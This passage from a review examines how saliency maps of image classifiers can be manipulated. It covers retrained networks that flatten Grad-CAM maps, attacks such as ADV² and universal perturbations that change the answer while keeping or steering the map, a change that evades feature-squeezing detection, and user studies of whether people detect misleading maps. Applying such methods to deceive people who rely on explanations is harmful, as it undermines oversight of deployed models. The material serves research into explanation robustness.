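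For ImageNet, Piland and colleagues retrained four networks for one pass through the data and measured how much the maps of 5,000 photographs changed. The values are mean squared differences, after stretching every map to run from 0 to 1. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each cell separately:

| Method | DenseNet | ResNet | Inception | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
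| DiffGradCAM (average) | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| DiffGradCAM++ (average) | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.036 | 0.144 |

On the first three networks, subtracting the average rival more than halved the change in Grad-CAM. This suggests that much of the manipulation added the same thing to every score, as Srinivas and Fleuret's observation would predict. On unmanipulated networks, the two methods produced nearly identical maps, so a user loses almost nothing by applying the remedy.

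It did not help on ConvNeXt, where DiffGradCAM changed slightly more than Grad-CAM. It also added little to Grad-CAM++, which was already much steadier than Grad-CAM on the other three networks. Piland and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the ImageNet networks after retraining, so it is unclear how well they still worked.

A more serious gap is that they trained the networks to fool ordinary maps and never tried to fool DiffGradCAM itself. The subtraction removes only what all the classes share. Suppose that the constant feature map in the 2-by-2 example has a weight of 100 in the dog score and 60 in the average rival's score, and that constants cancel its effect on both scores. Subtraction still leaves it a weight of 40, which adds 4,000 to every cell, so the map is as flat as before. The flat-map attack on VGG-16 would probably also survive the subtraction, because it feeds its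 constant into a layer that influences different classes by different amounts.

### What can an observer learn from a uniform map?

A uniform map gives every part of the picture the same score, and sometimes this is correct. For example, a classifier that separates day from night by the average brightness of a photograph gives every pixel the same weight, so its gradient map is uniform. The manipulated VGG-16 also has a uniform Grad-CAM map, even though it depends on the dog far more than on the sky. An observer can tell the two classifiers apart by covering different parts of the picture and running each classifier again.

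A uniform map is easier to notice than a plausible false map because it does not suggest a wrong reason for the prediction. Someone who sees a bright patch on a dog's collar may conclude that the network recognised the collar and look no further. A uniform map also looks broken to anyone who expects a heatmap to highlight something. Viering and colleagues consider their flat and smiley maps easy to detect because they are the same for every picture, and expect people to detect the semi-random maps only after looking at many of them. This is reasonable, but they did not test it on observers.

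Being noticeable need not defeat the attacker's purpose. A developer who wants to hide his classifier's use of race needs only a map that does not show it, and an attacker can use a flat map to cover a misclassification. Either of them can blame the flat map on the explanation method, and the excuse is believable because nearly uniform maps can arise by accident:

- **The network is very confident.** As the probability of the correct class approaches 1, the gradient of the loss approaches zero at every pixel. With two classes, it is proportional to $1 - P_c$, so at 99.99 per cent confidence it is a hundred times smaller than at 99 per cent, if the gradients of the scores stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise left over from training can easily dominate what remains. Rescaling then makes the noise look like a pattern.
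- **The evidence cancels in Grad-CAM.** If a feature map's gradient is +1 in half of its cells and −1 in the other half, the average is zero and the feature map drops out. If all the feature maps drop out, or their weighted sum is negative everywhere, the heatmap is blank.
- **The network reacts badly to any covering.** Bhalla and colleagues define an explanation as the smallest set of pixels that is enough to keep the output nearly the same when the others are replaced. They note that for a fragile network no small set may exist, because replacing even irrelevant pixels changes the output. The explanation would then have to include nearly the whole picture.

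These causes follow from how the methods work, but none of the papers measures how often they make the maps of ordinary networks uniform. Viering and colleagues say only that it is hard to rule out normal training producing a network on which Grad-CAM fails.

One flat map is therefore weak evidence of tampering, but the evidence is much stronger if a network produces flat maps for every photograph even though covering the object clearly changes its output.

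### Can an attacker flatten a map by changing only the picture?

All the uniform maps described so far come from changing the model. None of the input attacks above aimed at a uniform map or reported one. It seems to be an open question whether anyone has made one by changing the input. The survey by Baniecki and Biecek does not settle it, because it sorts attacks by what the attacker changes, not by what the resulting map looks like.

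Researchers could adapt the map-copying attack by Dombrowski and colleagues to test whether a map can be made nearly flat, because the attack's loss allows a flat target map. The attack has already made a map spell out a sentence, so a nearly flat one seems possible.

Some methods would be harder to manipulate than others. Gradient times input, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, always give a black pixel a score of zero. An attacker could brighten the pixel to 8 out of 255, the limit in many of Ghorbani and colleagues' examples. But to match the score of a pixel with a brightness of 200, its gradient (or, for Integrated Gradients, its average gradient along the path) would have to be 25 times as large as the other pixel's.

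## How can a map be made to support a wrong answer?

An attacker can change a picture so that a classifier gives the wrong answer and the saliency map seems to justify it. Most of the attacks described so far did not change the answer. An ordinary adversarial attack changes the answer without controlling the map, so the map may reveal the attack. If a classifier labels a photograph of a dog "bicycle" and the map highlights empty lawn, the label and the map both give an observer reason to suspect that something is wrong.

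In *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) work out what an attacker has to achieve when a person sees the picture, the predicted class and the map together. They argue their case without experiments.

### What an observer can compare

The first case is an observer who sees no map. Let $y$ be the true class of picture $x$, $f(x)$ the model's answer and $h(x)$ the class the observer would choose. The usual attack produces $f(x) \neq h(x) = y$, so the model is wrong and the observer is right. The error is dangerous in a self-driving car if the driver has no time to react, but an observer with time to check the answer can overrule it.

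Vadillo and colleagues also describe a less familiar attack, which they call human error confirmation. Suppose a doctor misreads a scan that the model would have read correctly. An attacker can make the model's answer $f(x)$ match her answer $h(x)$ instead of the correct answer $y$. She then loses the disagreement that might have made her look again.

With a map, the observer can also check whether the model's explanation $A_f$ agrees with the one she would give, $A_h$, and whether the map fits the predicted class. In the table, $\approx$ means that two explanations agree and $\sim$ means that an explanation fits a class.

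| Case | Answer | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, wrong map | $f(x) = y$ | $A_f \not\approx A_h$ |
| Wrong answer, map that fits it | $f(x) \neq y$ | $A_f \not\approx A_h$, $A_f \sim f(x)$ |
| Wrong answer, map that fits both classes | $f(x) \neq y$ | $A_f \approx A_h$, $A_f \sim y$ and $A_f \sim f(x)$ |
| Wrong answer, map that fits neither class | $f(x) \neq y$ | $A_f \not\sim y$, $A_f \not\sim f(x)$ |

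In the attack that moved the highlighting from a truck to a cloud, the classifier's answer was right but the map was wrong. Such an attack can still do harm. In one of Vadillo and colleagues' examples, a bank's model rightly rejects a loan application, but a false explanation prevents the applicant from correcting the real problem.

A map that fits a wrong answer may make the observer more confident in that answer. A map that fits both the wrong class and the correct one helps the attacker further, because it also matches what the observer would have highlighted. Vadillo and colleagues consider a map that fits neither class the hardest to use without anyone noticing.

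No formula defines $\sim$. Whether a map fits a class is a matter of judgement, and it depends on how much the observer knows.

### Four maps for one photograph

Vadillo and colleagues write that a convincing saliency map should highlight parts of the image that are visible to people, meaningful and relevant to the class. They cite Rudin's objection that a map shows where a model looks but not how it uses what is there, and they argue that an attacker can exploit this gap. They propose four strategies: highlight a chosen region, highlight irrelevant parts, highlight several regions, or make the map uniform.

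Suppose that a photograph shows a dog next to a bicycle on a lawn, and that the correct label is "dog". An attacker wants a different answer and can choose the map:

| Map | Predicted class | What an observer would probably infer |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle highlighted | "bicycle" | The network recognised the bicycle and named it instead of the dog. |
| Lawn highlighted | "bicycle" | The network has learned to associate lawns with bicycles. |
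| Dog and bicycle both highlighted | "bicycle", "cat" or another class | The network noticed both objects and based its answer on one of them. |
| Everything equally bright | Any class | The network judged the scene as a whole, or the explanation method failed. |

All of these inferences are wrong, because the network changed its answer in response to a perturbation that the observer cannot see.

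Highlighting the bicycle is probably the most convincing choice, because the map then marks an object in the picture that matches the answer. The attacker has to know the wrong class in advance to pick the right region, so Vadillo and colleagues recommend this strategy for class-targeted attacks. Highlighting the lawn does little to support "bicycle", but it can mislead a developer into spending weeks collecting photographs of dogs on lawns to correct a fault that the network does not have.

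A map that highlights both the dog and the bicycle fits the answers "dog" and "bicycle" equally well. If the answer is "cat", the observer will probably assume that the network misclassified the dog. The attacker can therefore use whichever wrong class is easiest to produce. A uniform map allows the same choice, but it gives the observer no particular reason to believe the answer. Vadillo and colleagues consider both kinds of map well suited to untargeted attacks.

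These pairings are only a rule of thumb. An attacker could first run an untargeted attack, see that it produces "bicycle", and then highlight the bicycle. A single region can also be ambiguous, because a map that highlights a dog's head fits any breed of dog.

### Why ambiguity might be the only way to mislead an expert

In their 2021 paper, Vadillo and colleagues argue that an attacker can convince an expert of a wrong answer only when the picture is ambiguous enough for more than one answer to be reasonable. They define an expert as someone who notices when a model's answer or explanation is wrong. No map will persuade her that a photograph of a dog alone shows a bicycle. In a photograph of a dog and a bicycle, she can see the bicycle and check that the map highlights it, so she has no grounds for objecting.

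Observers who know less are easier to mislead. Someone who cannot diagnose a skin lesion may accept a wrong diagnosis, but she may still know that the dark spot matters, so the map has to highlight it. Someone with no relevant knowledge may accept any combination of answer and map. If people have no time to check the output, as with an automatic filter for huge amounts of online content, the attacker can ignore the map.

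The claim about experts follows largely from the definition. Real experts make mistakes, and Vadillo and colleagues' own example of human error confirmation involves an expert misreading a scan. An attacker who can predict that mistake does not need an ambiguous picture.

An expert who accepts "bicycle" may also not have been misled very much, since there is a bicycle in the photograph. She is wrong only about which object the network would have named without the attack. That can matter if, for example, an airport scanner reports one item per bag, because an attacker could make it name an umbrella and leave out a knife. But this is a narrower deception than persuading an expert that a dog is a wolf.

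Vadillo, Santana and Lozano make a weaker claim in the later version, *Adversarial Attacks in Explainable Machine Learning*, published in a Wiley journal in 2025. They say only that it can be possible to convince an expert through ambiguity. They also add experiments with an attack similar to one that another team had already tested on a larger scale.

### Changing the class and the map together

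That attack, called ADV², comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*. The attacker chooses a wrong class $c_t$ and a target map $m_t$, and searches for a picture $x$ close to the original $x_0$ that minimises

$$-\log P_{c_t}(x) + \lambda\, \|g(x) - m_t\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $P_{c_t}(x)$ is the probability of the wrong class, $g(x)$ is the map, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the map in the search. Dombrowski and colleagues used a similar map term to copy maps, but their other term kept the output the same, while the first term here pushes it towards the wrong class. The first term is 0.69 when the wrong class has a probability of 0.5, and 0.01 when the probability is 0.99. At that point, the search has little left to improve except the map. Zhang and colleagues found it more efficient to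 run an ordinary attack for a few hundred steps before adding the map term.

They attacked four kinds of map:

- the gradient map;
- CAM, a forerunner of Grad-CAM that takes the weights of the feature maps from the network's last layer instead of from gradients;
- RTS, which trains a second network to produce the map in a single pass;
- MASK, which searches for a small region whose replacement with noise lowers the class probability.

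Attacking MASK takes a different procedure because MASK runs a separate search to produce each map. The attacker improves the map a little for the current picture, then changes the picture a little, and repeats. The attacker's estimate of the map drifts away from the one MASK would produce, so the attacker recalculates it from time to time.

For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly and picked a wrong class for each at random. The target was the map of the unaltered photograph, so a successful attack would change the answer and leave the map as it was. These are the results for ResNet-50. The distance is the average absolute difference per pixel from the original map, on a scale from 0 to 1:

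| Map | Photographs that reached the wrong class | Distance after an ordinary attack | Distance after the joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 100% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| CAM | 100% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| MASK | 98% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| RTS | 100% | 0.22 | 0.01 |

On a second network, DenseNet-169, the attack produced the wrong class for 96 to 100 per cent of the photographs. Both networks gave the wrong class an average probability of at least 0.98.

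The percentages cover only changes of class, so they do not measure how often the attacker got both the intended class and the intended map. For the maps, Zhang and colleagues report the average distance and the average intersection over union, which is the area that two highlighted regions share divided by the total area they cover. They call a map plausible if its intersection over union is above 0.5, and the average passed that threshold for all four methods. But at a value of 0.5, two regions of equal size share only two thirds of their area, so a third of the highlighting can be in the wrong place.

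Many of these successes would not fool anyone, because a wrong class picked at random from 1,000 is usually absurd. If a network labels a dog "teapot", an observer will reject the answer even though the map still highlights the dog.

Zhang and colleagues' skin-cancer test is more worrying because the map is ambiguous without the attacker having to highlight anything new. They attacked a competition-winning classifier that sorts pictures of skin lesions into seven diseases. For all four methods, the maps after the attack had an intersection over union above 0.62 with the original maps. Each picture shows one lesion, and a map that highlights it fits all seven diagnoses, as in Rudin's example of the husky and the flute.

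The altered pictures can still be detected in other ways. Feature squeezing, a method for detecting attacks, compares a network's answer for a picture with its answer for a simplified copy. When the copy was made by slight smoothing, the method detected about 99 per cent of the pictures that Zhang and colleagues had made to preserve the MASK or RTS map. They then changed the attack to keep the two answers alike, and detection fell to 16.5 per cent for MASK and 3.4 per cent for RTS. The maps stayed about as close to the originals as before.

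### Why a new answer does not force a new map

One might expect a large change in the answer to require a large change in the map. Zhang and colleagues examine this idea for Integrated Gradients. Let $u_i$ be the change in pixel $i$, and $v_i$ the gradient of the class probability at that pixel, averaged along the straight line from the original picture to the altered one. Then

$$\text{increase in probability} = \sum_i u_i v_i \;\le\; \sum_i |u_i v_i|$$

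The right-hand side is the total size of the scores that Integrated Gradients gives the altered picture, with the original as the baseline. Zhang and colleagues use this total in place of the change in the map. If an attack raises the probability of "bicycle" from 0.01 to 0.99, the total must be at least 0.98.

They acknowledge that this limit can be too loose to stop an attack. A total of 0.98 spread over the 150,528 colour values of a photograph averages less than 0.00001 per value. The limit also applies to the map for one fixed class, while software usually displays the map for the class the network predicts. Suppose the network gave "dog" a probability of 0.99 before the attack and gives "bicycle" 0.99 afterwards, and a black image scores near zero for both. The old map for "dog" and the new map for "bicycle" then each add up to about 0.99, so the completeness property allows them to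 be identical.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attack works because each method captures only one aspect of a network's behaviour. An attacker has to control only the aspect that the observer sees. Maps that the attacker did not target support this view. Pictures made to preserve the gradient map had CAM maps at a distance of 0.24 from the originals, compared with 0.22 after an ordinary attack. However, preserving one kind of map can partly preserve another. Pictures made to preserve the CAM map had RTS maps at a distance of 0.13, compared with 0.22. An observer who asks for a second kind of map therefore has a better chance of noticing the attack, unless the attacker targeted that method too.

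### Choosing where the highlighting goes

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the original map with an arbitrary target. They placed a rectangle or circle at a random position and asked for a map that was bright inside it and dark everywhere else, together with a random wrong class. On ResNet-50, the attack reached the wrong class for 99 per cent of the photographs with MASK and 100 per cent with the other methods. The resulting maps were closer to the targets than to the original maps:

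| Map | Distance from the target patch | Distance from the original map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| CAM | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| MASK | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| RTS | 0.07 | 0.49 |

With CAM and RTS, the attacker had almost complete control over the location. The evidence is weakest for the gradient map, where the difference is much smaller. Zhang and colleagues also used a map from a photograph of a third class as the target, and again every attack on the classifier succeeded. An attacker can therefore choose the answer and the map separately, at least with full access to the network and the explanation method.

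A random patch shows that an attacker can move the highlighting, but it gives an observer no reason to believe the wrong answer. The highlighted region must contain something that fits that answer. The examples in the journal article by Vadillo and colleagues come closer to this.

### X-rays, a retriever and a suit

Vadillo and colleagues attacked COVID-Net, a network that sorts chest X-rays into "normal", "Covid-19" and "pneumonia" with an accuracy of 92.6 per cent, and looked at its Grad-CAM maps. They started from one X-ray that the network had correctly labelled "Covid-19" and made five altered versions:

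| Answer after the attack | Grad-CAM map | What it illustrates |
|---|---|---|
| "Normal" | Moves to the centre and the right edge, mostly irrelevant areas | An ordinary attack that ignores the map |
| "Normal" | Same as the original | A wrong answer with the original map |
| "Covid-19" | Only the right half of the original highlighting | A right answer with a misleading map |
| "Normal" | Roughly even over both lungs | A wrong answer with a map that fits it |
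| "Normal" | Roughly even outside the lungs | A wrong answer with a map that fits neither class |

The even map over both lungs can make the answer "normal" persuasive, because it suggests that the network checked both lungs and found nothing. Vadillo and colleagues point out that the same map would be much less convincing next to "Covid-19", because a doctor would want to know where the signs of disease are.

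This example also shows that an input attack can steer Grad-CAM, and it comes close to showing that an attacker can flatten a map by changing only the picture. The attack produced a large, nearly even area, but the map is dark outside the lungs.

Vadillo and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs. One photograph, correctly labeled "curly-coated retriever", also shows a suit. The network classifies one altered version as "suit", and the map highlights the suit. It classifies another as "Irish water spaniel", a similar-looking breed, and the map highlights the dog. The network had already given the two breeds similar scores on the original photograph. It also classified altered versions of a photograph of a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog, as "kuvasz", "white wolf" and "Labrador retriever", each time with the original map. An observer who does not know the breeds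 well could accept some of these labels.

Each of these examples is a single picture that Vadillo and colleagues chose as an illustration, and they report no success rates. They thank two doctors for assessing the X-ray attacks, but that assessment was not a controlled test of whether such maps mislead doctors.

The four strategies therefore have very unequal support. Highlighting a chosen region has the most, from the random patches on four kinds of map and the picture with the suit. Some of the random patches must also have landed on irrelevant parts of the photographs, so they also support the strategy of highlighting irrelevant regions, as does the X-ray with the bright area outside the lungs. Only one X-ray shows a uniform map accompanying a wrong answer, and that map is uniform only over the lungs.

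Highlighting several regions has the least evidence behind it. In the picture with the retriever and the suit, each altered map highlights only one object, so none makes the answer ambiguous by highlighting both. The closest example is again the X-ray with both lungs highlighted. The journal article cites Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023) on several regions and uniform maps, but its own examples do not include a two-object map, which would best suit an untargeted attack. There is more evidence for another kind of ambiguity, in which the attacker keeps the original map and changes the answer to a class that depends on the same region.

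### One perturbation for every picture

ADV² needs up to 1,000 steps for each picture. In *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations*, Ning, Dai and colleagues (2024) looked for a single perturbation that changes the classifier's answers for most pictures without changing their maps. An attacker could compute it once and add it to pictures made later.

They trained a second network, a generator, to turn random noise into the perturbation. After each attempt, they added the perturbation to a batch of training pictures and adjusted the generator to reduce the loss

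$$\max\{\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifier}},\, \delta\} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{map}}$$

The first loss falls as the classifier's answers get worse, and the second is the difference between the old and new maps. Once the first loss drops below the threshold $\delta$, the maximum stays at $\delta$ and training reduces only the difference between the maps. Ning and colleagues introduced the threshold because changing the answer conflicts with preserving the map, since a perturbation changes the answer most easily in the regions that a map is likely to highlight.

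They tested the method on ImageNet photographs, children's chest X-rays with the classes "pneumonia" and "normal", and a collection of scenes in six classes. The next table gives results for DenseNet121 with one of their two generators. The overlap is the intersection over union with the original map, and the comparison is with the better of two ordinary universal perturbations, which ignore the map:

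| Pictures | Map | Answers changed by the joint attack | Overlap, ordinary perturbation | Overlap, joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | CAM | 76.6% | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| ImageNet | Grad-CAM | 77.5% | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | RTS | 77.3% | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Chest X-rays | CAM | 83.8% | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Chest X-rays | Grad-CAM | 81.1% | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Chest X-rays | RTS | 76.1% | 0.72 | 0.85 |

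On the six classes of scenes, the joint attack changed only about half of the answers.

Ning and colleagues conclude that people cannot tell the new maps from the originals. The figures do not support this for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, where the overlap was 0.51, so about a third of the highlighting could have moved. That overlap was only 0.05 higher than with the ordinary perturbation, which left much of the highlighting in place without any attempt to preserve the map. A moderate overlap is therefore not strong evidence that the joint attack controls the map. The joint attack succeeded most clearly with RTS on chest X-rays, where it raised the overlap from the ordinary perturbation's 0.72 to 0.85.

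The attacker also has less choice of wrong class than with ADV². When Ning and colleagues required one particular wrong class, the overlap for CAM on ResNet18 fell from 0.65 to 0.53. Their method aims to preserve the original map, so it uses none of Vadillo and colleagues' four strategies. A wrong answer will look convincing only if it fits what the original map highlights. This is quite likely with two classes of chest X-ray, because both answers concern the lungs, but it depends on luck with 1,000 classes of photograph.

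### Attacks without the weights, and attacks with a patch

Zhang and colleagues and Ning and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's weights. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2023) describes an attack that does not need them. It uses the scores that the target system returns, along with other networks, because a perturbation that fools one network often fools another. The paper reports a high success rate against ResNet and DenseNet with CAM maps, which it compares with the original maps by appearance and intersection over union. As in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, the attack aims to keep the original map. It therefore makes a wrong answer easier to hide, but it adds no evidence that an attacker can make the map highlight a new region.

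Other attackers use an adversarial patch, a conspicuous pattern that covers a small part of the picture and can be printed and placed in a real scene. Ning and colleagues note that Grad-CAM can reveal where such a patch is. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2019) worked on patches that cause an error without being highlighted, which Vadillo and colleagues classify as a wrong answer with a map that still fits the true class. For an observer, this would be worse than an invisible perturbation spread over the picture, which no map can pin to one region. A patch has a definite location, so if covering it restores the right answer, a map that does not highlight it has missed the cause of the error.

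## Do people notice misleading maps, or believe them?

People who look at saliency maps usually learn which parts of an image a classifier uses, but they are much worse at working out how it uses them. The experiments with human participants provide only indirect evidence about whether people can tell that somebody has manipulated a map.

### Two studies in which maps exposed mistakes

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a bad classifier to test whether LIME explanations would help people notice its flaw. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to label animals by the snow. They then showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had called one husky in snow a wolf and one wolf without snow a husky. The students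 said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the explanations for the same ten photographs.

Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 participants trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might use. Afterwards, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

That is a large change, but the study had no comparison group. Some students may have changed their minds because being asked the same questions again suggested they had missed something. The fault was also unusually easy to see on a map, because the snow lies outside the animal and its position alone reveals the rule. If the classifier had confused the two animals' ears, the map would have highlighted the ears, as it would for a good classifier.

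In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) used unaltered photographs that a classifier confidently gets wrong, such as an accordion that ResNet-50 labelled "breastplate". They randomly assigned 160 people to four groups of 40, who saw no explanation, saliency maps, example pictures, or both maps and examples. For each photograph, participants chose which of two labels they expected the network to give. When the network was wrong, the two options were its label and the correct one.

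The published regression coefficients imply roughly these chances that a typical participant predicted the network's answer:

| Photograph | No explanation | Saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Natural adversarial image, network wrong | 26% | 49% |
| Ordinary photograph, network wrong | 27% | 44% |
| Ordinary photograph, network right | 97% | 95% |

Without an explanation, people mostly assumed that the network would classify an image as they did. With maps, they caught nearly twice as many errors on the adversarial images and rarely expected an error where there was none, but they still missed about half of the errors. On ordinary photographs, the small loss in the last row matters because most classifiers are right most of the time. If both kinds of mistake count equally, by these figures maps improve predictions overall only when the network is wrong more than about one time in seven.

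### Noticing a feature is easier than predicting the answer

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) measured both what people noticed and what they could predict. The 64 participants, who had technical backgrounds, each predicted whether a VGG-16 network would recognise the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. To help them decide, they saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results. Half also saw LRP maps of those examples, but no one saw a map of the photograph they were judging.

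The maps strongly affected what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network responded to, and Alqaraawi and colleagues counted how many were things a map could highlight, such as legs or an outline. These made up 84 per cent of the features listed by participants with maps and 55 per cent of those listed by participants without them. But the maps had little effect on prediction. Participants with maps were right 60.7 per cent of the time and those without 55.1 per cent, a difference of less than one photograph out of 14 that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045).

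The network's mistakes were the hardest to predict. Across all groups, participants correctly predicted 79 per cent of its successful recognitions, but only 47 per cent of the cases where it reported an animal that was not there and 37 per cent of those where it missed one, both below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that noticing a feature was not enough because a map does not show how much the feature matters or how it combines with others. A map also cannot highlight brightness or contrast, which are properties of the whole image. Participants without maps mentioned background and colour more often, so the maps may have drawn attention away from properties that mattered.

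A larger experiment had more favourable results for some tasks. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 crowd workers to test six kinds of map. Participants studied five pictures with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones, and went through this three times. The maps appeared only with the studied pictures, so nobody could read the answer off a map during the test. One comparison group saw no maps. Another saw maps that mark visually striking parts of a picture without using the network, in case simply seeing a heatmap made people pay more attention.

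About 240 people remained in each task after Colin and colleagues had removed uncooperative participants, or 30 per group. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in the last round:

| Task | No map | Map unrelated to the network | Gradient | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62.9 | 61.4 | 73.3 | 84.1 | 78.0 |
| Two families of leaf | 78.6 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 86.3 |
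| Kit fox or red fox | 58.8 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 54.1 | 61.4 |

In the first task, the classifier again relied on the background. Over all three rounds, people did significantly better with maps from Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a method that covers parts of the picture than with no map. The improvement in the LIME study therefore probably didn't come only from asking people twice. Some maps also helped people learn how a network told two unfamiliar families of leaf apart. No method helped significantly with the foxes, which the network often confused.

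Colin and colleagues argue that the maps failed here because they showed where the network looked but not what it responded to there, which is the limit Rudin illustrated with the husky and the flute. To check this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The maps helped less when these regions were more similar, and the foxes' regions were very similar. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three tasks that also differed in other ways, such as how much the participants already knew about the animals or plants.

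They also found that the usual measure of faithfulness, how fast the classifier's score drops as the highlighted pixels are removed, did not predict which maps helped people. An accurate map may not help people if they cannot work out a rule from it.

Neither experiment tested whether people can tell a network that needs two regions from one that needs only one of them. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) comes closer. It showed participants an explanation of one picture, then asked them to predict the classifier's output when only a new selection of patches was visible. A person who wrongly thought that either region was enough would make a mistake when only one of them was visible.

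### Faults that nobody has been warned about

In the husky task, the background is easy to suspect. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people find a fault when they do not know what to look for. The researchers trained some networks on animal pictures or X-rays in which an added signal, such as a text tag, appeared with only one class. A network could then recognise that class by the tag instead of by the animal or the contents of the X-ray.

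In their user study, 200 people judged classifiers of dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Adebayo and colleagues warned one randomly chosen group that such signals might be present and told the other nothing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings for those who saw only predictions and those who saw SmoothGrad maps as well:

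| Classifier | Participants | Predictions only | With SmoothGrad maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Not warned | 4 | 4 |
| Sound | Warned | 3 | 4 |
| Relies on the added signal | Not warned | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the added signal | Warned | 4 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations they tested was effective for people who had not been warned. Among people who had been warned, only the group that used TCAV rejected the faulty classifier, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user names in advance.

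Judging by the median ratings, the maps seem to have made people more hesitant to recommend the faulty classifier. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions recommended it as readily as the sound one. With maps, the median rating dropped from 4 to 3. But a rating of 3 would not keep a faulty classifier out of a hospital, and the warning did not lower it any further.

Separate measurements suggest why the maps did not help more. Adebayo and colleagues added a tag to pictures of dogs and compared the resulting maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The SmoothGrad maps had a structural similarity (SSIM) to the ideal of 0.76 for a network that relied on the tag and 0.73 for one that did not. The maps highlighted the tag almost equally clearly for both networks, so even a careful observer would have had trouble telling them apart.

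### Maps that do not belong to the model

An experiment by Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, comes closest to a test of false maps. They asked 1,058 crowd workers to guess people's ages from photographs and assigned them at random to groups of about 83. Some worked alone and some also saw the guess of a fairly accurate network. Three further groups saw the same network's guess with one of these maps:

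- an Integrated Gradients map of that network, which mostly highlighted the eyes, the lines on the face and the mouth;
- a map of a different network, which Chu and colleagues had trained on photographs whose background brightness gave away the age, so that it often highlighted the background as well;
- a random pattern near the edge of the picture, which had nothing to do with the face or with any network.

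| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Network's guess | 8.4 |
| Network's guess and its own map | 8.0 |
| Network's guess and the other network's map | 8.5 |
| Network's guess and a random map | 8.7 |

The network's guess made participants more accurate, but none of the maps made a significant difference to accuracy. The maps also did not significantly change participants' trust in the network, even when its guess was poor. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close each participant's guess came to the network's. Participants later rated how reasonable and easy to understand the explanations were, giving the real maps 5.37 out of 7, the other network's maps 5.05 and the random ones 4.71.

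Some people noticed the problem. One described the explanations as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another wrote that the network had done a poor job of recognising the face, but that the ages sounded mostly correct, so they "sort of went with it". People can notice a bad map and still accept the answer, so an attacker may succeed even if the map looks wrong.

The result should not reassure or alarm anyone too much. The experiment was too imprecise to rule out that the random maps reduced trust by as much as 1.48 years. A guess of 43 instead of 38 also sounds reasonable by itself, unlike the label "bicycle" on a photograph of a dog. And since the network's own map did not significantly increase trust compared with no map, a convincing false map might not have increased it either.

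Studies of this kind can also miss effects because of how they ask their questions. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2020) points out that true-or-false answers reward lucky guesses and hide a participant's second choice. Its participants instead spread their belief over several labels, which can reveal when a map makes a wrong label somewhat more credible but not the top choice.

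Ratings have a different weakness, which is that a favourable one is poor evidence that a map is true. People in the age experiment gave random patterns 4.71 out of 7. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) also relied on ratings. It asked 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps from three differently trained networks. For 60 pairs of picture and map, they rated whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it led them to trust the classification. Such questions are a good way to find out which maps people prefer, but not whether those maps are true.

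### Doctors and the wider evidence

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. Of the 47 that compared people who had maps with people who had none, 55 per cent found a benefit, 30 per cent found harm and 70 per cent found no effect. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent because one study can find different effects in different conditions. The percentages don't measure the size of the effects, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis.

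Maps helped most consistently when people were looking for a bias in the classifier, as in the husky study. They helped much less when people classified the pictures themselves with the classifier's assistance, as most doctors would. Several studies found that maps made people agree with a classifier more often without making them more accurate.

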